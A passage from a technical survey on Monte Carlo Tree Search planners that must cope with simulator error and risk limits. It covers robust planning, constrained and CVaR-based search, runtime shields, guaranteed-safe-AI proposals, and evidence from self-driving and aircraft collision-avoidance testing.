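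The largest gain came when the lava was moved, which is probably a bigger change than the set allows for. The cautious route happened to suit the new layout. Caution can therefore help outside the set, but it isn't guaranteed to, and the other route could have done better in a different layout. On a second grid, where the agent slips two-thirds of the time, rMCTS lost only about 2% and gained about 9% in the worst case.

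Shazman and colleagues tested Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, on an 8×8 map. The agent really moved in its intended direction 40% of the time. The simulator was right about this except beside the holes, where it was too optimistic by an amount equal to the radius. The average returns were:

| Simulator's error beside holes | Ordinary Sparse Sampling | Robust Sparse Sampling |
|---|---|---|
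| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.177 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.171 |
| 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The difference at 0.1 is well within chance, but the others are not. An ordinary planner with a correct simulator scored 0.249, so robust planning recovered only part of the performance lost to the simulator's error. It also had a large advantage, because the researchers applied the robust backup only beside the holes, exactly where the simulator was wrong.

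The other test was balancing a pole on a cart, with a narrow zone where the real noise was higher than the simulator assumed. The robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when the extra noise was small and better when it was large. Its performance hardly changed because it had planned for high noise.

### Robustness or better search?

A robust planner can also win because it searches better, and several of the most impressive results are hard to interpret for this reason. Dam and colleagues used a 4×4 Frozen Lake, 4,000 simulations and a radius of 0.5. Here the slip rate is the probability that a random action replaces the chosen one. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal:

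| Slip rate in simulator | Real slip rate | Nominal | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 15% | 18% | 55% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% | 12% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 7% | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 71% | 71% | 62% | 72% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 34% | 39% | 33% | 45% |

(Chi-squared distance measures each error relative to how likely the simulator considered that outcome.)

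Robust planning leads 58% to 15% in the first row, but the real ice was less slippery than the simulator assumed, so this result doesn't test protection against unexpected danger. In the second row, the simulator was correct, yet two of the robust planners succeeded more than three times as often as the nominal one. The nominal planner's search had probably not converged, because with a correct simulator and enough search it should earn at least as much reward on average as a robust planner.

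The fourth row supports this explanation. When the real slip rate was 0.3, the nominal planner succeeded 71% of the time with a simulator that had no slipping and 10% with the correct one. A simulator without slips has one outcome per action, which makes the tree much smaller and easier to search. Dam and colleagues suggest that planning for uncertainty may encourage more reliable strategies even when the simulator is correct. That may contribute, but it doesn't explain why the nominal planner did so much better with a wrong simulator.

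The last row is a better test of safety because the ice was much more slippery than expected. The Wasserstein version led 45% to 34%. With 100 runs for each figure, a gap this size could be due to chance.

Dam and colleagues' Gambler's Problem raises a similar doubt. A gambler starts with 5 units and tries to reach 10, betting any amount each round. They report that when the simulator's chance of winning a bet was 50% or more, the nominal planner made one large bet and failed badly if the real odds were worse. The robust planners made a series of smaller bets and did better.

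However, with a 60% chance of winning each bet, betting everything succeeds 60% of the time, while betting one unit at a time succeeds about 88% of the time. At 40%, betting everything succeeds 40% of the time and small bets only about 12%. No strategy beats betting everything when the odds are below 50%. So a nominal planner that expected 60% should have made small bets, and if it did stake all its money, worse odds can't explain why it lost to the robust planners. Search error again seems likely to be part of the reason.

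Massas and Indelman compared CAR-MCTS with other planners on a 16×16 Frozen Lake. The real slip rate was 0.05, and the simulator's ranged from 0.01 to 0.6. Looking 11 steps ahead, CAR-MCTS kept nearly the maximum return at simulator slip rates up to 0.5. Nominal UCT and Robust-Power-UCT deteriorated sharply as the mismatch grew, and looking further ahead brought them no comparable benefit. At 0.6, CAR-MCTS declined too, because its set of plausible models had become so large that it planned too cautiously.

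In most of these tests, the simulator exaggerated the danger. Planning for an even worse case would not obviously correct that error, so some of CAR-MCTS's advantage probably came from its more efficient search. The planners had only 20 to 200 simulations per decision, and a slip could carry the agent up to eight cells in any direction, so there were hundreds of possible next states. When Massas and Indelman limited slips to neighbouring cells in a related test, several of the other planners improved substantially, while CAR-MCTS's performance changed little.

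That related test also included Robust Sparse Sampling. It was often no better than nominal UCT, even with about 10 times as many samples as the other methods, and using over 70 times as many brought inconsistent gains. Shazman and colleagues' own results were stronger, but the simulator in their tests was too optimistic, which is the situation robust planning is meant for.

Speed is a clearer advantage of CAR-MCTS. In a test with 80 simulations per decision, it took 5 to 6 milliseconds whether the grid had a hundred states or over a million, while Robust-Power-UCT's time rose from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds. Robust-Power-UCT's worst-case calculation covers every state, whereas CAR-MCTS works only with the states it has sampled and treats the rest as a single group. The test favoured CAR-MCTS because any state could follow any other, but many practical problems do have too many states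 to list. Robust Sparse Sampling's running time doesn't depend on the number of states either, but in another test it reached the 20-second limit when looking only six steps ahead.

### How large should the set be?

For their comparisons, Massas and Indelman set the radius to the smallest value that included the real environment. They could do this because they had chosen the real slip rate themselves. Shazman and colleagues also knew how wrong their grid simulator was. Engineers deploying a system would not have this information, and if they did, they could correct the simulator instead. These experiments therefore show what robust planning can achieve with a well-chosen set on grids and other small test problems, but not how often engineers would choose a good set.

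Using one large radius everywhere is not a safe substitute. With Dam and colleagues' total-variation radius of 0.5, the worst-case model can shift half of the probability at every step. Almost every route across a frozen lake then looks disastrous, so the planner has little basis for choosing between them. This may be why their total-variation version hardly improved on the nominal planner. When they varied the Wasserstein radius in the Gambler's Problem, small radii did better if the real odds were at least as good as those assumed in planning, and large radii did better if the real odds were worse.

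Shazman and colleagues say that estimating the radius reliably is an open problem, especially when the environment changes over time. Uncertainty Adapted MCTS has the same weakness because it relies on an estimate of the simulator's error.

Engineers can make the choice of radius easier by working out how wrong the simulator would have to be to change the decision. For the ledge, the decision changes at a slip rate of 2.15%, so they only need to know whether the rate on wet rock could plausibly be higher. If a few measurements on a safe patch of wet rock suggest a rate of around 5%, the robot should walk round, whatever the radius. If the plausible rates lie on both sides of 2.15%, the radius decides the route, and the engineers need to justify the radius they chose.

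## Putting a limit on risk during the search

A robust planner can guarantee a minimum average reward, but a plan with a good average can still have a high chance of a fall. Engineers have to set a separate limit on that chance, and the search has to enforce it. Since 2018, researchers have built such limits into Monte Carlo Tree Search in several ways. Most of these methods can keep simulated risk close to the chosen limit, but few account for errors in the simulator.

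### Why the average does not limit risk

Arriving safely by the ledge earns 20, falling scores −100, and taking the long route earns 10. A planner that maximises the average score will take the ledge whenever the chance of a fall is below 1 in 12, or 8.3%. That limit follows from the rewards and changes with them, even though nobody chose it directly. If the operator raises the reward for arriving by the ledge to 50 because a delivery is urgent, the limit rises to 26.7%.

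Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) give a more extreme example in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*. One policy gives a reward of 10,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while another gives 100 with a probability of 99%. The first has the higher average, 100 against 99, but the agent gets nothing 99 times in 100.

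Designers can try to limit risk by raising the penalty for a fall, but they can only find the right penalty by trial and error, and sometimes there isn't one. Suppose that, before any penalty, one route earns 10 with no risk of a fall, a second earns 12 with a 4% risk, and a third earns 20 with a 10% risk. Under a 5% limit, the second route is the best permitted choice. It beats the first only if the penalty is below 50, and it beats the third only if the penalty is above 133, so no penalty makes the planner choose it. Ayton and Williams (2018) use a similar example in *Vulcan* to argue for handling the limit directly.

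### Four ways to measure risk

The usual framework is a constrained Markov decision process, which gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The planner maximises the reward while keeping some measure of the total cost below a limit. Three such measures are common, and a fourth usually replaces the average as the thing to optimise:

- Expected cost is the average total cost.
- A chance constraint caps the probability of a stated bad event, such as a fall.
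- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within a stated worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%.
- The entropic risk measure is (1/β) × ln(average of e^(βZ)), where Z is the total cost. The exponential gives large costs much more weight. With β near 0 the measure is close to the average, and as β grows it approaches the worst case.

Suppose a robot can cross a hillside by four routes that earn the same reward but damage the robot differently. An accident means damage of 10 or more, CVaR covers the worst 5% of trips, and β is 0.05:

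| Route | Damage | Average | Chance of an accident | CVaR | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | Always 8 | 8.0 | 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Stream | 12 on 20% of trips, otherwise 0 | 2.4 | 20% | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Slab | 50 on 3% of trips, otherwise 0 | 1.5 | 3% | 30.0 | 5.8 |
| Ridge | 150 on 0.1% of trips, otherwise 3 | 3.1 | 0.1% | 5.9 | 21.8 |

The choice of measure alone can decide the route. The slab has the lowest average damage, the gravel has the lowest chance of an accident, the ridge has the lowest CVaR, and the stream has the lowest entropic risk.

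The chance constraint doesn't depend on how bad an accident is, so the slab's rating would be the same if the damage were 5,000 instead of 50. CVaR accounts for severity, but it averages the ridge's rare disaster with many ordinary trips. The entropic measure gives that disaster a lot of weight, but the result has no simple interpretation and depends heavily on β. The slab would be best with β close to 0, and the gravel would be best with β = 1.

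If there is only one kind of accident, and it ends the trip, the designers can give it a cost of 1. The expected cost then equals the probability of an accident, so one method can handle both kinds of limit.

The designers also have to say what period a limit covers. If every trip carries a 5% risk of a fall, a robot that makes 20 trips has a 64% chance of falling at least once.

### A price on cost

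Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, introduced the first tree search for problems with a limit on expected cost. Their algorithm, CC-POMCP, also works when the planner can't observe the whole state. It puts a price λ on cost and selects actions by the score

mean reward − λ × mean cost + exploration bonus

After each simulation, the program compares the estimated risk of the action it currently favours with the limit. It raises the penalty on risk if the estimate is above the limit and lowers the penalty if the estimate is below it, so designers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

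Suppose the robot's designers remove the −100 for a fall, count each fall as a cost of 1 and limit the expected cost to 0.01. In the simulator, the short route then earns 19.2 on average at an expected cost of 0.039, and the long route earns 10 at no cost. The planner prefers the short route if the penalty per unit of cost is below about 234, and the long route if it is above that. At about 234 the two routes tie, and the best policy within the limit is to choose between them at random, taking the short route on about 25% of trips. The robot then earns 12.3 on average and falls on 1% of trips.

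Randomising is acceptable if the limit applies to the average risk over many trips, but a robot sent onto the ledge still faces a 3.9% risk. Ayton and Williams designed their algorithm to avoid random choices, partly because fixed policies are easier to interpret and repeat.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the penalty for risk converges to the right value as the number of simulations grows. In practice, the search has to choose an action while the penalty is still changing. It uses its simulations on risky actions when the penalty is too low and on overcautious ones when it is too high.

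### Trade-off curves and the remaining allowance

*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) does not need a single penalty per unit of cost. At each node, the search stores a curve showing the highest reward it has found for each level of expected cost. For the robot, the curve is a straight line from the long route (cost 0, reward 10) to the ledge (cost 0.039, reward 19.2). The points between them are random mixtures of the two routes.

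During backpropagation, the program combines the curves of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. It then merges the curves of the available actions and discards any point that another action or mixture beats. To choose an action, it mixes the corners of the curve just below and just above the limit so that the expected cost equals the limit.

After each real move, the planner must work out how much of its cost allowance is left. Kurečka and colleagues found that two earlier methods do this unsoundly. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.5, and an action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The bad state always costs 1, which adds 0.5 to the expected cost and uses up the whole allowance, so the planner must incur no cost in the good state. But CC-POMCP, one of the two methods, keeps an allowance of 0.5 in both states. It uses that allowance in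 the good state, which brings its expected cost to 0.75.

Lee and colleagues describe an update that accounts for the outcome, but it assumes the search has fully converged, and their published pseudocode uses a simpler rule. Threshold UCT divides the allowance between the possible outcomes in advance. In this example, it would allow a cost of 1 in the bad state and 0 in the good one, which averages 0.5.

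The other unsound method is Chatterjee and colleagues' RAMCP, short for "risk-aware POMCP". It ignores the limit while building the tree, then solves a linear programme to find a permitted mixture of actions. After a chance event, it can increase the allowance so much that the limit no longer has any effect.

Kurečka and colleagues compared the three methods on grids where an agent collects gold and avoids traps, and on a map of Manhattan with realistic traffic. In Manhattan, the agent earned 1 for each maintenance job it completed and incurred a cost of 0.1 if it arrived late. They tested about 4,000 combinations of map, limit and other settings, with 300 runs of each. The table shows how often the average cost stayed within the limit when the planners had the most time to think:

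| Task | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | Chatterjee's RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grids, traps can destroy the agent | 78% | 59% | 69% |
| Large grids, traps can destroy the agent | 76% | 77% | 40% |
| Small grids, traps charge a fixed cost | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| Large grids, traps charge a fixed cost | 81% | 91% | 52% |
| Manhattan | 75% | 94% | 25% |

CC-POMCP obeyed the limit most often in Manhattan, but mainly by refusing almost every job. Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much there. It complied less often, partly because of how compliance was measured. A planner that uses its whole allowance will, by chance, have a measured average slightly above the limit about half the time. Under a more lenient test that allowed an excess of 0.05, Threshold UCT complied in every Manhattan setting. However, some of the limits were only 0.15, so this test let a planner exceed them by a third.

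Kurečka and colleagues also prove that if some policy can meet the limit, then with enough simulations Threshold UCT's expected cost will exceed the limit by at most a chosen margin, however small. The proof and the experiments both assume that the planner samples from the environment it acts in, so they cover errors from limited search but not errors in the model.

### Removing dangerous branches

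A planner can also enforce a limit by not searching actions that look too risky. But early risk estimates are noisy, so the search may reject a good action after a few unlucky simulations.

In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) therefore train a separate "safety critic" before deployment. They assume engineers have a fast, rough simulator for planning and a slower, more accurate one for training. They collect data in the accurate simulator while varying the penalty on cost, so the data include both reckless and careful behaviour. The critic, a group of neural networks, learns from these data to predict the future cost of each action.

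When the search expands a node after t steps, it calculates

cost so far + γ^t × predicted future cost

for each action and leaves out those that exceed the limit. On a task in which a robot samples rocks, C-MCTS earned more than a version of CC-POMCP and broke the limit less often.

If the networks disagree too much about an action, the program ignores their prediction. It removes an action only when it has a trusted prediction of high cost, so it keeps any action whose prediction it ignores. This seems the wrong default for a safety device. In one test, a strict threshold for disagreement made the program ignore most of the predictions, and its average cost went over the limit. With a looser threshold, the average cost stayed within the limit.

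C-MCTS can correct for a poor planning simulator, and it had no violations in a grid world designed to test this. But its limit on risk depends on the accuracy of the simulator used to train the critic. In another test, that simulator overrated the robot's sensor by up to 11.7% in one version and 32.5% in another. The larger error led to more violations because the critic had learned to rely too much on the sensor.

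*Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Carpin, 2024) prunes actions by their probability of failure instead of their expected cost. The motivating example is a robot that collects soil samples in a vineyard and has to finish before its battery runs out, although travel times are random. For each action, the search estimates the reward and the probability that the robot will eventually run out of battery, and it discards actions for which that probability is too high. After each leg, the robot subtracts the time it spent from its budget and plans again. This corrects the remaining budget but not the model of travel times, which Carpin assumes is known.

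Vulcan, Ayton and Williams's algorithm, checks each possible sequence of events separately. For a sequence without a failure, it calculates a local risk,

(1 − Π(1 − r)) / Π(1 − r)

where r is the probability of failure at each step and Π means the product over all the steps. For four ledge steps at 1%, this is 0.0394/0.9606, or 4.1%. Ayton and Williams prove that if every failure-free sequence a policy can produce has a local risk below the limit, the policy's total probability of failure is below it too. The division makes up for counting sequences that end in failure as zero.

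Vulcan can handle large problems because it can check one sequence without knowing the rest of the policy. It took three minutes to find a policy for a problem with about 3.5 × 10^13 states. The test is stricter than necessary, since it rejects a policy with one risky branch even if the other branches are safe enough to compensate. On problems small enough to solve exactly, this strictness reduced the reward by a few percent on average.

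If the search stops early, the guarantee covers only the part of the tree explored so far, and a danger even one step beyond that part counts as zero risk.

### Controlling the worst outcomes

Limits on expected cost allow a very bad outcome if it is rare enough. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, therefore put the adjustable price on CVaR. Their algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, comes with a guarantee. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, then with probability 1 − δ the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε, provided that every internal node of the tree has at least

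4/w² × ln(2K/δ) / ε²

visits. Here w is the worst share of cases that CVaR covers, K is the number of separate limits, and a single step costs at most 1. For one limit on the worst 10% of cases, with δ = 5% and ε = 0.1, each node needs about 148,000 visits. Rare outcomes make up a small part of any sample, so halving w quadruples the requirement.

The "true" CVaR in this theorem is the value that the simulations would converge to. If the simulator's probabilities are wrong, the guarantee applies to the CVaR calculated from them.

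Zhang and colleagues' second algorithm, W-MCTS, is meant to cover model error as well. It adds a safety margin to the estimated CVaR, proportional to

ε₀ / √N

where N is the number of visits to the state and ε₀ is a starting allowance for error. After 10,000 visits, the margin is 1% of its starting size. This is reasonable for sampling error, or if each visit provides new data from the real environment. But visiting a state in a fixed simulator reveals nothing about how the simulator differs from reality, so the margin disappears while the model error remains.

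The theorem for W-MCTS is also weak when the allowance, ε₀, is small. It guarantees safety with a probability of at least 1 − 2/T² − 2e^(−2ε₀²), where T is the number of simulations. This bound is negative unless ε₀ is more than about 0.59, and ε₀ must be about 1.36 for the bound to reach 95%.

In simulated highway driving, W-MCTS had an average reward of 0.84 and a CVaR of 0.24, compared with 0.41 and 0.70 for ordinary MCTS. The improvement is large, but it is unclear whether W-MCTS met its limit of 0.2 per step, or 4 in total over 20 steps. If the reported CVaR figures are totals, even ordinary MCTS was well within the limit. If they are averages per step, W-MCTS exceeded it in all four driving environments. Zhang and colleagues also credit the safety critic to Lee's team, so their results for "C-MCTS" may not represent Parthasarathy's algorithm.

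*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, from January 2026, minimises entropic risk without setting a limit on it. Planners generally can't solve a problem one step at a time under a risk-sensitive criterion, but they can with entropic risk. The search keeps the usual structure and replaces each average with an entropic estimate. At depth h, it multiplies the risk parameter β by γ^h, where γ is the discount factor, because discounting makes later costs smaller.

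The paper proves that the estimate at the root converges to the best possible entropic risk, with an error that shrinks as t^(−1/2) after t simulations. But the error bound also contains the factor e^(2βR), where R is the largest possible cost. With costs scaled so that R = 1 and with β = 25, this factor is about 5 × 10^21, so the bound is too loose to guarantee much for a search of realistic length.

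The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a simulated robot packed groceries into bags and tried not to crush or spill anything. Using 5,000 simulations per decision, it had 40 accidents in 500 episodes with β = 1, and 7 (1.4%) with β = 25. An adapted version of an older method did about equally well, with 5 accidents at the higher setting. But the designers could only choose β and see what accident rate resulted, so they couldn't have specified 1.4% in advance. As with CVaR-MCTS, the guarantee applies to the environment the program samples from, so it doesn't cover errors in the model.

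Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, apply a risk measure directly to model error. Their algorithm is called RAMCP, for "Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning", but it is unrelated to the RAMCP that Kurečka and colleagues tested. It starts with a list of possible models and a probability for each. It averages over chance outcomes within each model, then applies a risk measure such as CVaR across the models. To do this, it alternates between improving its plan and shifting probability towards the models in which the plan does badly.

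Suppose the ledge is dry with probability 80% and wet with probability 20%, and the planner considers the worst half of its belief. The wet ledge then gets a weight of 40%, because it makes up 20 of the worst 50 percentage points:

| Plan | Value if dry | Value if wet | Average over the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the ledge | 15.3 | −2.3 | 8.3 |
| Test the rock, then take the ledge only if it is dry | 14.8 | 9.5 | 12.7 |

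The planner therefore tests the rock first. It guards against errors in the model but still benefits from learning, unlike robust planners that assume each step can go wrong separately. Sharma and colleagues prove that one version of the algorithm converges to the best policy by this measure. A faster version has no such guarantee but did about as well in their tests. This protection covers only the listed models.

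### A 5% limit on the ledge

Suppose the robot must keep its chance of falling below 5% per trip. Its simulator uses a slip rate of 1% per step, which gives a 3.9% chance of a fall on the short route. The planner therefore permits that route and chooses it for its higher average reward. But the rock is wet, so the real slip rate is 5% and the true chance of a fall is 18.5%.

Better enforcement of the limit would not prevent this. Threshold UCT would compute an expected cost of 0.039, and Vulcan would compute a local risk of 4.1%. A safety critic trained in the same simulator would, at best, also predict 3.9%. More simulations would only narrow the planner's estimate around the wrong figure.

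A limit enforced in a simulator directly limits only simulated risk. Its effect on real risk depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the event being limited. A model can predict average rewards well and still predict that event poorly. For example, MuZero's model could predict a slightly lower reward instead of occasional falls.

On the ledge, a small error in the simulator's slip rate is enough to break the limit. The long route has the better average only if the slip rate is above 2.15%, but the risk of a fall passes 5% once the slip rate is above 1.27%. A simulator that is accurate enough to rank the routes may therefore not be accurate enough to enforce the limit.

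Applying the limit to the highest plausible slip rate can reduce the danger. The two robots with different amounts of data had upper estimates of 4.7% and 1.2%. At those rates, their chances of a fall are 17.5% and 4.7%, so only the second may take the ledge. Neither estimate covers wet rock if all the recorded steps were dry.

### Runtime shields

A runtime shield is a separate program that checks each action just before the system carries it out. It blocks an unsafe action or replaces it with a safer one. Some shields instead give the planner a list of permitted actions before it chooses.

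Because the shield is separate from the planner, it can catch a bad action whether the cause was too little search, a misleading value network or a programming mistake. Engineers can keep the shield much simpler than the planner, which makes it easier to test or verify, and they can replace the planner without changing the shield. The shield can also use information that the simulator lacks, such as a reading from a moisture sensor.

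But a shield also needs a model to predict which actions are dangerous. If it uses the planner's 1% slip rate, it will approve the ledge. A rule that forbids the ledge whenever the rock is wet would prevent the accident, but only if the sensor works and somebody knew beforehand that water mattered. A shield that uses the planner's simulator would mainly catch search errors, so a shield is most useful when its model has different weaknesses from the planner's.

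The shield also needs a safe alternative to the action it blocks. Before the first step, the robot can take the long route. After two steps along the ledge, it is two steps from either end, so at a slip rate of 5% the risk is 9.8% whether it goes on or turns back. A shield that considers only the next step would therefore intervene too late. The shield has to look far enough ahead to keep the robot out of positions with no safe way back.

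### Proposals to make AI safe this way

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the safety of much more general AI systems on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof can instead put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

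For the robot, the simulator would be the world model, and a 5% limit on falls would be the specification. The verifier would calculate 1 − 0.99^4 and prove that the ledge is within the limit. The proof would be correct, but the robot would still fall on 18.5% of its trips when the rock was wet. The advantage of this approach is that a reviewer could see the assumed 1% slip rate and ask whether it holds in the rain.

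Yann LeCun proposed a related design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The designers build some of these costs in permanently, and LeCun describes such built-in objectives as guardrails. He argues that the system would be more controllable than a language model because it can act only by optimising the objectives it has been given.

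However, the guardrails apply to predicted outcomes. If the world model wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the guardrails won't stop it, and the search may favour that action because of the error. Tian and colleagues saw this happen with ordinary objectives, and a guardrail calculated from the same predictions would probably have the same weakness.

The main objection to both proposals is that nobody has an adequate world model or specification for open-ended settings. A model of a robot on a ledge needs only a few variables, and the accident to avoid is obvious. A general assistant that writes software and gives advice affects people, companies and other AI systems, whose reactions are much harder to model. Harm is also hard to define, since the same chemical instructions may help one reader make a medicine and another a poison.

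Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model needs only enough detail for the system's task and the specification. Supporters of this approach would also have the model represent its own uncertainty, and would switch the system to a simple backup when observations no longer match the model's predictions.

The reply is convincing for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, but less so for general assistants. Switching to a backup also works only if the mismatch is detected before it causes harm. On a wet ledge, for example, a fall may be the first clear sign that the slip rate is wrong.

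As of 2026, research on these ideas is active, but tree search still offers only narrow guarantees. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding a programme based on the three-part design in 2024, and LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models. CAR-MCTS's proofs hold only for a given set of simulators and a given number of steps, and the world models that Alrasheed and colleagues tested on robot-arm tasks were reliable only five to ten steps ahead. No such guarantee seems to exist yet for a general-purpose AI system in open-ended use.

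## Evidence from driving, aviation and industry

Most of the planners described so far have acted only in software, many of them in the same simulator they searched, so the tests couldn't reveal model error. Better evidence about safety comes from tests where the planner has to act somewhere else. From least to most independent, the main kinds of test are:

- Same simulator: the planner acts in the environment it searches.
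- Different simulator: the test environment behaves differently, but engineers built both and may have left the same things out of each.
- Recorded data: surrounding cars repeat what real drivers once did, but can't respond to the planner.
- Physical hardware: the planner controls a real machine, usually with a person ready to intervene.
- Live deployment: the planner does its normal job for real users.

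There is much less evidence from the last two kinds than from the others.

### Other drivers react

Other drivers respond to what a car does, whereas a rock is equally slippery whatever route the robot plans. Suppose a car is about to change lanes, and a vehicle in the next lane is 20 metres behind and 5 metres per second faster. A simulator that assumes everyone keeps their speed predicts a collision in four seconds. A real driver who reacts after one second and brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², would match the car's speed with 10 metres to spare. The planner therefore rejects a lane change that would probably have been safe.

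A planner that expects other drivers to brake can pull out in front of one who is looking at a phone. More search can make this worse, because if every driver in the simulator always gives way, many of the highest-scoring plans will force other drivers to brake.

Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues (2026), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, tested a planner with a deliberately simple model of other drivers, in which surrounding cars keep their speed and direction. But in the tests, every car on the simulated lane-free road ran the planner and kept adjusting its speed and position.

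When the planner ran 500 simulations per decision and accounted for cars both ahead of it and behind it, there were no collisions at any of three traffic levels, the heaviest of which was 12,000 vehicles per hour. When it accounted only for the cars ahead, collisions brought the heaviest traffic to a halt.

The wrong assumption probably did little harm because the cars replanned every quarter of a second. In that time, a neighbouring car braking at the maximum rate ends up only 16 centimetres from its predicted position, compared with 10 metres after two seconds. The traffic was also unusually cooperative, since every car used the same planner and made room for faster ones, which human drivers do less consistently.

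This study also tested a neural network without search. The network, trained to copy the decisions of 1,000-simulation searches, did better than searches with very few simulations but had more collisions than longer searches. Using the network to guide the search gave the best results, with no collisions in light traffic after only 100 simulations.

The choice of simulated drivers can also change which planner looks best. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, scored the same planners in two kinds of traffic. In one, cars followed a fixed rule that reacts only to the vehicle ahead. In the other, a model trained on real driving controlled the cars most likely to interact with the planner. The scores, out of 100, combine safety, progress and comfort on a set of difficult situations:

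| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (simulates several plans and picks the best) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (a network that imitates human drivers) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Replay of the human driver's recorded route | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed chooses its plans by simulation, though without tree search. It builds them from the same type of car-following rule that controlled the rule-based traffic, which may have given it an advantage there. The low score for real human driving suggests that the rule-based traffic was unrealistic. Even in the learned traffic, PDM-Closed avoided major failures, such as serious collisions, slightly more often than PlanTF (80.9% of situations against 79.4%), so most of its disadvantage there was in other aspects of driving.

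### A tree-search planner on public roads

The strongest driving evidence comes from the self-driving car company Motional. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a planner based on MCTS on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver ready to take over. They believe this was the first test of MCTS for self-driving cars on public roads, because earlier work had stayed in simulation.

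The search controls only the car's speed along its lane. It looks eight seconds ahead in half-second steps and runs 400 simulations. It produces 100 promising plans rather than a single action, and a network trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving picks the most human-like plan. Another network predicts where the surrounding cars will go, and the search keeps those predicted paths fixed whatever the planner does.

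Computing time limited the design of *TreeIRL*. The planner had to finish within 100 milliseconds, but a version that used a learned policy throughout the search took 912. Replacing the policy with a simple car-following rule reduced this to 10 milliseconds. Versions guided by the learned policy tended to have fewer collisions but made less progress. The planner in *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (2025) was also slow. It typically took 114 milliseconds when it discarded unpromising branches and 196 when it didn't, with occasional much longer delays.

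Tomov and colleagues compared their planner with three others. The first, "MCTS alone", carries out the search's top plan without the network that scores plans. The second, DriveIRL, has a scoring network but selects from a fixed list of plans instead of searching. The third is DriveIRL with a filter that removes plans likely to cause a collision.

| Planner | At-fault collisions in 134 recorded cut-ins | Front collisions in 717 full-system simulations | Safety takeovers on the road | Miles per takeover |
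|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL | 19% | 3% | 15 in 268 miles | 17.9 |
| MCTS alone | 31% | 4% | 15 in 116 miles | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 16% | 3% | 13 in 88 miles | 6.8 |
| DriveIRL | 34% | 5% | 45 in 64 miles | 1.4 |

(A cut-in is a car moving abruptly into the lane just ahead.)

TreeIRL went more than twelve times as far between takeovers as DriveIRL. But adding the filter to DriveIRL closed much of that gap and brought it close to MCTS alone. Much of the benefit of search may therefore have come from checking plans for collisions, which a simpler program can also do. TreeIRL, which combines search with a scoring network, still did better than MCTS alone or DriveIRL with the filter, by margins that chance would not easily explain.

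The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. The two versions of DriveIRL used different software from the others to turn plans into movements, because each planner worked better with its own. A takeover also reflects the safety driver's judgement, and the team's simulations of the incidents showed that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision.

Simulation poorly predicted how much the planners would differ on the road. TreeIRL and the filtered DriveIRL had the same collision rate in the full-system simulations, but TreeIRL went 2.6 times as far between takeovers on the road. In those simulations, the surrounding cars replayed recorded movements and couldn't react to the planner. The planner also assumes that other cars won't react, so the simulations couldn't show whether that assumption was dangerous. Only the road test could show this, but it didn't include lane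 changes, where reactions matter most.

### Searching for failures in aircraft collision avoidance

MCTS can also test safety systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and gives instructions to climb, descend or hold vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the older TCAS.

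In adaptive stress testing, the search acts as an opponent. It chooses the random events in a simulated encounter, mainly how the pilots fly when they have no instruction to follow, and tries to bring two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. This counts as a near mid-air collision. The search scores each encounter as follows:

- at every step, it adds log p, where p is the probability density of the random events at that step;
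- if the encounter ends in a near collision, it adds a fixed bonus;
- otherwise, it subtracts the closest distance between the aircraft.

Subtracting the distance guides the search towards a failure before it has found one. The logarithms favour likely failures over unlikely ones, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For example, a failure that needs three events with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 has a combined probability of 0.025, so it scores higher than one that needs three events with probabilities of 0.2 each, which has a combined probability of 0.008.

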